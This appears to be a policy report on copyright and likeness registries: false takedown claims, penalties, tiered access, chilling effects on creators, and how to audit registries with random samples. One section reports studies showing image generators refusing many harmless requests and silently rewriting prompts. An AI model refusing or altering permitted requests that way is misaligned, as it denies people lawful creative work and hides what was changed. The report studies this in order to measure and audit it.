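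Stephanie Lenz tested the rule in court. In 2007 she posted a 29-second video of her small son dancing in the kitchen while Prince's "Let's Go Crazy" played in the background. Universal, which managed Prince's songs, had it removed. YouTube restored it about six weeks later, after Lenz objected, and she sued Universal. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that senders must consider fair use before they send a notice, but that a sender who sincerely believes the use is unlawful is not liable, even if that belief is unreasonable. The court let Lenz seek nominal damages, and the parties settled in 2018.

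The best outcomes for victims have been modest. In 2015 a court ordered Nick Steiner, press officer of the British group Straight Pride UK, to pay about $25,000 for a false notice against a student journalist. Steiner never appeared in court. Most of the award was for legal fees, and only $960 was for the journalist's time. The company that hosted the journalist's blog was also a plaintiff, which few uploaders can expect.

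German law is stricter. Someone who intentionally or negligently has a platform block another person's work, or a work in the public domain, owes damages to both the platform and the uploader. Platforms must also shut out claimants who do this repeatedly, and must try to ensure that the same public-domain work isn't blocked again. That last duty addresses a problem the Content ID audit found with free classical recordings, where a successful dispute releases only one video.

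Article 23 of the DSA uses suspension instead of damages. After a warning, a platform must temporarily stop processing notices or complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. The rule applies equally to claimants who send notices and uploaders who file complaints, but platforms have used it almost entirely against uploaders. Maynard counted 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025 and 438 for unfounded notices. YouTube issued about 92% of the complaint suspensions.

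The imbalance may have causes other than bias. Far more people file complaints than notices, and claims in private systems such as Content ID may not count as notices. The totals also cover every kind of content and come from the platforms themselves. Still, given the history of fake copyright notices, it is hard to believe that only 438 senders on all the largest platforms met the test. Platforms can usually suspend an uploader without risk, but suspending a major claimant could start a quarrel with a business partner.

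Suspension should work better against likeness claimants than against anonymous senders like Christopher Brady, because someone who has proved their identity can't easily return under another name. But it creates a problem that copyright does not prepare operators for. If the minister's office loses the right to file claims because it filed too many against satire, it can't respond when a fraudster later puts her face in an advertisement. The operator should suspend only her automatic privileges, or her claims against material marked as satire, and still let her report fraud and sexual fakes.

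The NO FAKES bill would set a $25,000 minimum penalty for each knowingly false notice, so victims would not have to prove a financial loss. It would also require senders to consider satire in good faith, which would in effect write part of the *Lenz* ruling into law. If a rights holder's software sent a million notices without any such review and 1% wrongly claimed that no exclusion applied, the minimum penalty would be $250 million, though the amount paid would depend on how many victims sued.

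### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose a false claim brings in $1 if it stands. If the uploader gets it reversed, the claimant loses the dollar and pays a penalty. If r is the chance of reversal and F is the penalty in dollars, the claim earns (1 − r) − rF on average, so it loses money once F is greater than (1 − r)/r.

Uploaders reversed about 0.35% of Content ID claims in 2025. At that rate, only a penalty above about $288 per reversal would deter a claim worth $1. If uploaders disputed 10% of claims and kept winning two-thirds of disputes, a penalty of about $14 would be enough.

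These amounts assume that every reversal leads to a penalty. If only one reversal in a thousand led to a successful lawsuit, the bill's $25,000 would average $25 per reversal. Even that rate would mean about 8,700 successful lawsuits a year at Content ID's 2025 volume. The last column of the table shows the most valuable false claim that such a penalty would deter.

| Claims disputed | Claims reversed | Penalty per reversal needed to deter a $1 claim | Claim that $25,000 deters if one reversal in 1,000 brings a penalty |
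|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51% | 0.35% | $288 | Up to 9 cents |
| 10% | 6.7% | $14 | Up to $1.81 |
| 50% | 34% | $2 | Up to about $12.70 |

The table assumes that uploaders dispute false claims at the same rate as all claims, and win those disputes as often. They probably dispute false claims more often, since people with a good case have more reason to object, so the necessary penalty is probably smaller. If uploaders got one false claim in ten reversed, a $9 penalty would deter a $1 claim. But a deliberate thief can choose targets who are unlikely to object, such as owners of dormant channels, and the penalty for those claims would have to exceed $288.

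Charging claimants $288 for every reversed claim would be unfair as well as expensive. At 2025 volumes it would cost them about $2.5 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the $12 billion that, according to Arnórsson and colleagues, YouTube had paid out through Content ID in total by 2024. Many of these claimants would be honest. Arnórsson and colleagues also cite a small study by Berkowitz, in which claimants released 8 of 29 disputed claims and let the other 21 expire. The charge would therefore often punish claimants for missing a deadline. The operator would have to limit penalties to proven abuse, or to claimants who lose far more often than others in the same business.

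False claims meant to silence someone are harder to deter. A thief loses the revenue when a claim fails, but the minister's office keeps what it gained if the sketch was offline until polling day. Even if every such claim were reversed, the penalty would still have to exceed the value of those days offline. Claims made for money would need no penalty if reversal were certain and the platform returned everything the claimant had collected.

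A registry would deter more false claims by raising the number of disputes and reducing what a claim can gain than by announcing a large fine. A small penalty that the platform applies automatically may deter more than a large one that requires a lawsuit. For example, a record label with millions of claims would care about losing automatic blocking for a month, and the platform could impose that without a judge.

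### Separating detection from remedy

An operator can give many people access to matching but let far fewer act on a match, as Arnórsson and colleagues suggest for copyright. A full version would have three levels.

Anyone who passes an identity check would see a list of outputs that may contain their likeness or work. They could manually request removal of one output at a time, and a reviewer would decide each request. Automatic blocking would be available only to claimants who had proved both identity and ownership and whose earlier claims had rarely failed. A claimant who lost too many disputes would drop back a level but could still see matches.

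Giving registrants only a list of matches, without automatically blocking videos or redirecting revenue, limits the harm from bad entries and matching errors. MediaMuv could not have collected revenue from such a list. In the earlier example of a registry with 100,000 faces, the software made about 951,000 false matches a day. Automatic blocking would wrongly remove nearly a million videos daily. With detection alone, each registrant would see about ten irrelevant videos a day. Reviewing them would be tedious, but the matches alone would not block any videos.

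On YouTube, creators using likeness detection have asked for few removals. Reviewers also reject a much smaller share of removal requests as likely false ownership claims when they come from people with the Copyright Match Tool, which only lists possible copies, than when they come from people using the open form. This evidence is encouraging, but the tool's users are mostly established creators, who may be more careful anyway. Nobody has randomly given similar claimants different powers and compared the results.

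Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can name expert organisations as trusted flaggers. Platforms must handle these organisations' notices of illegal content first, but still decide each one themselves. A regulator can withdraw the status if too many of an organisation's notices are poor. A registry could likewise give talent agencies priority, and withdraw it for all of an agency's clients if too many of its claims are refused.

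Rights holders object that wide access to matching leaves them to file requests by hand, which a studio whose character appears in thousands of new videos a day doesn't want to do. Smaller owners have told the U.S. Copyright Office that they can't get into Content ID or afford similar tools. Tiers would give those owners access to matching and let the studio keep automatic blocking as long as it kept its error rate low. Platforms probably haven't offered more of this already because the operator would have to pay for the extra reviewers.

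A sexual fake or a fraudulent advertisement can do serious harm within hours, so anyone with a verified identity should have a faster way to dispute one than a manual request. The operator would then need to watch for claimants who describe satire as fraud to use the faster route.

The table sets each design against the failure it addresses and shows where the evidence comes from.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Source of the evidence | Faces and voices | Style |
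|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Platforms uphold wrong removals | One laboratory experiment; thousands of EU rulings | Game modelled on copyright notices; EU cases mostly about other subjects | Probably carries over, if reviewers decide within days | Doubtful, since reviewers have no settled rule on who owns a style |
| Material stays up | Claimants gain silence during a dispute | German law and C-401/19; no good count of results | Copyright | Length limits don't carry over; a parody statement may, with exceptions for fraud and sexual fakes | Carries over well, because imitation of a style is rarely urgent |
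| Escrow | Claimants collect revenue that isn't theirs | YouTube's practice; the MediaMuv case | Copyright | Only if a registry pays claimants | Only if a registry pays claimants |
| Damages and fines | Knowing false claims | A few lawsuits; the deterrence sum | Copyright | Weak unless many victims sue | Weak, because few claims about style are plainly false |
| Suspension for misuse | Repeat abusers | DSA counts for late 2025 | All kinds of content | Carries over, but can leave a real victim unprotected | Probably carries over |
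| Detection without automatic blocking | Bad entries and wrong matches take effect at once | YouTube's removal figures; no controlled test | Copyright and faces | Best supported here; needs an identity check first | Limits the harm, but the matches themselves are unreliable |

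## Measuring the lawful work that is lost

An operator needs to know how much lawful work its registry stops to tell whether outside review, fines or tiers of access are working. Only some of that loss is recorded. If a claim takes down the comedian's sofa sketch, YouTube keeps the video, the claim and any dispute. If an AI tool refuses the comedian's prompt, only the company running the tool has a record. If the comedian drops the idea after hearing about another comic's trouble, there is no record.

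Researchers know most about wrongful removals and least about work that people never made, although the unmade work may be the larger loss. They have tried to estimate that loss by asking people what they would do after receiving a legal notice, tracking what people did after receiving a real one, and interviewing artists.

### What people expect to do after a notice

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked 1,212 American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical events. In one, they received a legal notice, much like a DMCA takedown notice, about something they had posted. In another, a friend posted about receiving such a notice. The table shows how many expected to change their behaviour.

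| Imagined event | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | Less likely to share things they had made | More careful about what they say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 60% | 78% |
| Vague law against online harassment | 39% | 34% | 69% |
| Friend receives a legal notice | Not reported | Not reported | 76% |

The figures on sharing matter most for registries because they cover photographs, songs and posts that people made themselves, which are nearly always lawful. A notice about one post could make people hold back unrelated work that nobody had complained about.

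Penney also asked what people would do if they thought the notice was mistaken. 34% said they would challenge it, 36% said they wouldn't, and 30% didn't know. Of the last two groups, 81% gave the cost as a reason, 66% the time it would take, and 34% not knowing how. These answers are consistent with the low dispute rate for Content ID, although disputing a Content ID claim involves no legal fees.

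The percentages show how many people expected to hold back, not how much work they would withhold. People also predict their own behaviour badly, and it is easy to say they would be "more careful". The respondents came from an online crowdsourcing service and were somewhat younger than American internet users in general.

In *Privacy and Legal Automation*, Penney (2019) combined survey answers with an analysis of 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received DMCA notices. The results suggested that notices probably discourage women and poorer people more than others, and that telling people about their legal rights can reduce the effect. A registry could test the second finding cheaply by adding a plain explanation of the uploader's rights to a random half of its claim messages and comparing what the two groups post afterward.

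Rights holders doubt that the problem is large. Copyright Alliance's *Section 512* (2017) reports a survey in which almost none of the individual creators had ever received a takedown notice. The group, which represents copyright owners, concluded that the procedure does not harm creativity. The survey is some evidence that notices rarely reach individual creators, but people can also react to notices that others receive, as Penney's respondents expected to. Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler and Zacher (2021)* summarises a large survey of people who make fan works. About 75% were unfamiliar with the DMCA, yet most regarded it or Content ID as a hurdle to their creativity.

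### What people did after a real notice

In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2020) followed 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received a takedown notice from a copyright enforcement bot. They used an interrupted time series of 5,171,111 tweets to compare posting trends before and after the notice. On average, the accounts posted less after the notice, and their daily number of public tweets went from rising to falling. Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023) reported the same results in a later version, with a probability below one in a thousand that chance alone would produce a drop that large.

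Something other than the notice could explain the drop. Bots are more likely to flag people who are posting unusually often, and those people's posting would probably have slowed anyway. The 2020 version was preliminary, and the researchers planned a follow-up with a matched comparison group. Their count of tweets also doesn't separate lawful posts from infringing ones, so part of the drop may be the intended effect of copyright law.

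YouTube could run a better comparison with data it already has, between uploaders whose videos scored slightly above Content ID's threshold for a match and uploaders whose videos scored slightly below it. The two groups should be very similar, except that only the first received claims. If the first group then posted less, the claims would be the most likely reason. Outsiders can't do this study because YouTube doesn't publish the scores.

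### Removals on YouTube

Gray and Suzor (2020) took a random sample of 76.7 million YouTube videos and trained software to find four disputed kinds: full films, gameplay, sport, and tutorials on bypassing copy protection. They recorded whether each of the roughly 13 million videos it found was still available and, if not, the reason YouTube gave. The most common reason was removal by the uploader, followed by closed accounts and then Content ID blocks. DMCA notices were the least common.

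Removal rates were very high for full films and sport but low for gameplay, apparently because most game publishers don't enforce their rights against it. When a gameplay video was removed over copyright, the claimant was usually a music company. An overall removal rate would have hidden these differences, which is a good reason for a registry to publish figures by kind of use.

Gray and Suzor measured which videos disappeared, but not whether they should have. Their largest category, videos removed by the uploader, is also ambiguous, because an uploader might delete a video out of embarrassment or out of fear after a claim. *Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement on YouTube* (2019), which describes an earlier sample of 59 million videos, tested whether each was available two weeks after publication. A sketch that YouTube blocked for the ten days before an election and then restored would have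 counted as available.

### Artists who change their work in advance

Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed 14 artists in EU countries between May and July 2022. Nine had lost a post over copyright or knew someone who had. Most said they changed work before posting it or withheld it. A Bulgarian artist deleted or distorted the sound of videos filmed at shows where music was playing. A Romanian artist asked friends in bands and her boyfriend, who composed music, for music she could use safely. A Greek artist made no short videos because working out which music each platform allowed felt "like a guessing game".

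Some of these changes did little harm, since a video may be just as good with a different song. Others removed something of value, such as the sound of a live event. Few of the artists appealed, and many learned the rules from colleagues' stories rather than from the platforms.

The interviews show how self-censorship happens but not how common it is. The 14 interviewees volunteered after taking part in a larger survey, and most were visual artists who used social media for marketing. The interviews also can't show what changed under Article 17, the platform-liability rule in the EU's 2019 copyright directive, because many countries were still writing it into national law at the time. Most of the artists said moderation had not increased over the previous year, although the incidents they remembered were fairly recent.

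In a larger project, *Impact of content moderation practices and technologies on access and diversity*, Schwemer, Katzenbach and colleagues (2023) looked for effects of copyright moderation on YouTube itself. They examined blocked and deleted videos from 2019 to 2022 and the diversity of what YouTube offered in four EU countries. They concluded that copyright rules and moderation strongly affected diversity and may have reduced it, but that the data available to researchers could not fully confirm this. They called for laws that require platforms to give researchers access to data.

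### Refusals by image generators

Researchers can test an AI generator by sending it requests that they have already decided it should accept or refuse. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 4,600 image requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. One asked for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, and two image generators refused it. The researchers tested several generators on 1,800 of the harmless requests and 1,785 harmful ones.

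Google's Imagen 3 refused 36% of harmless requests that touched on individual privacy, the category closest to likeness. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of these requests when developers called it directly and 88% when people used it through ChatGPT. Because refusal rates for the same model can differ this much between products, an auditor has to test each product separately.

Cheng and colleagues found that generators that blocked more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would be perfect agreement). They also tried rewriting requests so that the generators would accept them, but this often changed the meaning. A user who gets a picture of something else may not realise that a filter was involved, so silent rewriting is even harder to audit than refusal.

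The refusal rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by keeping only requests that another model tended to refuse. Newer generators have since replaced the ones they tested.

Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested fourteen image generators in March 2026. They wrote 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Two-thirds of the prompts described the subject without naming it. All eleven generators that companies run as private services refused some prompts, but at widely varying rates, with the fewest refusals for logos. Every generator, including the three that the team ran on its own machines, readily produced some recognisable characters, people or logos.

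The researchers work for Sony, which has an interest in how well these filters work because it owns films, music and games. Their test can show where filters let protected subjects through, but not how many refusals were wrong, because every prompt started from a protected subject. To find out whether a filter also stops amateurs' own superheroes, an auditor could reuse the method and add an original character for each famous one. Both teams tested picture generators, so refusals by video generators may follow a different pattern.

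### Work that protection might encourage

A registry may also lead people to publish work they would otherwise keep private. A singer who fears voice clones may post more songs if a platform will find the clones, and a woman targeted by sexual fakes may return to making videos. If so, counting only the lawful work a registry blocks would overstate the harm.

The closest evidence concerns laws against online harassment. In *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, Citron and Penney (2019) argue that such a law encourages victims to speak by showing them that the public values their participation. They report that 67% of respondents said the law would either not affect how much of their own work they shared or lead them to share more. They also found that women responded to the law more favourably than men.

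The data come from the survey Penney used to study chilling effects. In the earlier article's fuller breakdown, 51% expected no change in what they shared and 34% expected to share less, which leaves about 15% who expected to share more. More than twice as many people were put off as encouraged. Women's answers were more positive than men's by an average of about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, which does not mean that most women would publish more.

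Women in the survey were also more likely than men to say that a personal legal notice would make them speak less. The people who gain most from protection may therefore also be the easiest to silence with a wrong claim. A registry that gives uploaders clear notices and a simple dispute process would help in both cases.

There is even less evidence about copying itself. Dergacheva and Katzenbach interviewed a Croatian tattoo artist who said that artists who show work online have to accept that someone may steal it, but she kept posting. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether people make or share more after joining a likeness registry. YouTube could do one, because it opened likeness detection in stages and left some countries out. It could compare the change in how much creators posted after becoming eligible with the change among similar creators who were not yet eligible. Comparing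 people who enrolled with people who didn't would be less reliable, since those who enrol may already be planning to post more. YouTube should also count parodies of the newly eligible people, to see whether any increase in posting came with a drop in parody.

### Ways to audit a registry

An auditor can submit test outputs whose status is known, as Arnórsson and colleagues did with free classical recordings. For a likeness registry, volunteers would enrol their faces, and the auditor would upload genuine footage of them, fakes they had approved, fraudulent advertisements, parodies, and videos of their siblings. This would reveal both wrong claims and missed fakes, and nobody outside the test would need to see the videos.

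People disagree about what counts as parody, so several reviewers should judge each test video before the auditor uses it. The auditor should report disputed videos separately rather than discard them, because a registry is most likely to get those wrong. Even a good test set can't give the error rate for real uploads, since the auditor chose how many videos of each kind to include.

To measure how much lawful work is lost, an auditor needs a random sample of real claims, including undisputed ones. Reviewers have to agree in advance on what counts as wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* describes a study of comments deleted from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in those countries. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the platform and country. But platforms and page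 owners may delete legal comments under their own rules, so these percentages aren't error rates. A registry's reviewers would also have to say whether they were applying the law or the registry's rules.

Refused prompts leave no output to review, so the AI company could rerun a random sample of them in a closed test system with the registry check turned off and have reviewers judge the outputs. The company would need to remove personal details from the prompts first. It would also need to leave other safety checks on so that the audit didn't produce sexual images of children or other illegal material.

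Outside researchers need records too. Penney told Lumen that the 2019 article would not have been possible without its archive of takedown notices. But companies decide which types of notice and which details to share (Holland and Bavitz, 2019). A log of refusals would need fixed fields for the date, product, type of entry, stage of the check, rule applied, and whether the tool rewrote the prompt. Most researchers could work with those fields alone, and approved teams could examine a sample of the prompts under supervision.

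An auditor should count claims by claimant and by kind of use. A registry with a 1% overall error rate might still have one agency half of whose claims are wrong, or might block most of the satire it checks. In the Content ID audit, one claimant accounted for almost a fifth of the wrongful claims on classical recordings.

### A sample of 500 blocks

Suppose a platform blocked 1 million videos last year under its likeness registry, and no one disputed the blocks. An auditor draws 500 of the videos at random, and reviewers find that 25 were wrongly blocked. The estimated error rate is 25/500, or 5%.

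The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about 0.97 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For this platform, the interval is equivalent to about 31,000 to 69,000 wrong blocks a year.

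The table shows how the interval narrows as the sample grows, if reviewers still find 5% wrong. The hours are based on two reviewers each spending ten minutes on every video.

| Blocks sampled | 95% interval | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1% to 9% | 33 hours |
| 500 | 3.1% to 6.9% | 167 hours |
| 2,000 | 4.0% to 6.0% | 667 hours |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 3,333 hours |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the registry, so YouTube would learn almost as much from a sample of 500 about 2.49 billion undisputed Content ID claims as about 1 million blocks. Uploaders won about 8.66 million disputes in 2025. If they disputed half of all wrong claims, a random sample of 500 undisputed claims would contain about two wrong ones. If they disputed one in ten, it would contain about 16, and if they disputed one in fifty, about 85. In about a month, one person could review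 the sample and settle much of the argument about what the low dispute rate means, though they would often need licence records as well as the video.

If reviewers find no errors in 500 blocks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which at Content ID's volume would be 15 million mistaken claims a year. Reviewers can also report errors that aren't there. If they mistake 2% of correct blocks for errors, they will report about ten in 500 even when the registry has made none. Having two people review each video independently, and a third settle disagreements, would reduce these false reports.

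Rare kinds of video need their own samples. If only 20 of the 500 blocks were satire and 8 of those were wrong, the estimated error rate for satire would be 40%, with an interval from about 20% to 60%. An auditor who cares about satire should sample several hundred blocked satirical videos separately, then weight the results so that the overall rate reflects the registry's real mix.

### What registries publish

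YouTube publishes more about Content ID than about any other system described here. For the second half of 2023, YouTube counted 1,008,498,132 automated claims and 3,723,117 manual ones. Uploaders disputed 0.42% of the automated claims and 0.97% of the manual ones. YouTube cites this difference when describing how well it has tuned its detection, but uploaders may be more likely to dispute a claim that a person made by hand.

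In the same six months, YouTube blocked more than 4 million uploads because they copied videos it had already removed after copyright requests. If the original removal was wrong, every later block repeated the mistake. YouTube gives no error rate for these blocks either.

The table lists the figures a registry should publish and what was public as of early December 2026.

| Figure | Content ID | YouTube likeness detection | AI image generators |
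|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matches or refusals | Yes | No | No regular count |
| What each match triggered | In part | Only that removals are few | No |
| Disputes and their outcomes | Yes, but without separating released claims from expired ones | No | No |
| Time taken to decide disputes | No | No | No |
| Error rate in a random sample | No | No | No |
| Results on test outputs | No | No | OpenAI reports how many forbidden pictures its checks catch, not how many harmless requests they refuse |
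| Counts by claimant | No, only totals for each tool | No | No |
| Counts by kind of use | No | No | Some test results by type of harm, with none for likeness |

AI companies also describe their filters unevenly. Hoag and colleagues note that Google says it checks for celebrities in both the prompt and the finished image. OpenAI's document on DALL·E 3 listed five safety measures, only one of which mentioned intellectual property.

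Error rates and counts reveal little about how a filter works, though operators may object that detailed figures would help people evade it. Publishing every test video would be riskier because a company could adjust its system to pass that test, so the auditor should keep some of the videos secret. A registry can name ministries, studios and agencies that file many claims, but it should not name a private person who asked it to remove a sexual fake.

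A registry should give an outside auditor a complete list of its blocks and refusals, without personal details, and let the auditor, rather than the operator, pick a random sample to examine. Urban and colleagues, by contrast, had to work with the takedown notices that companies chose to share with Lumen, most of which had gone to Google.
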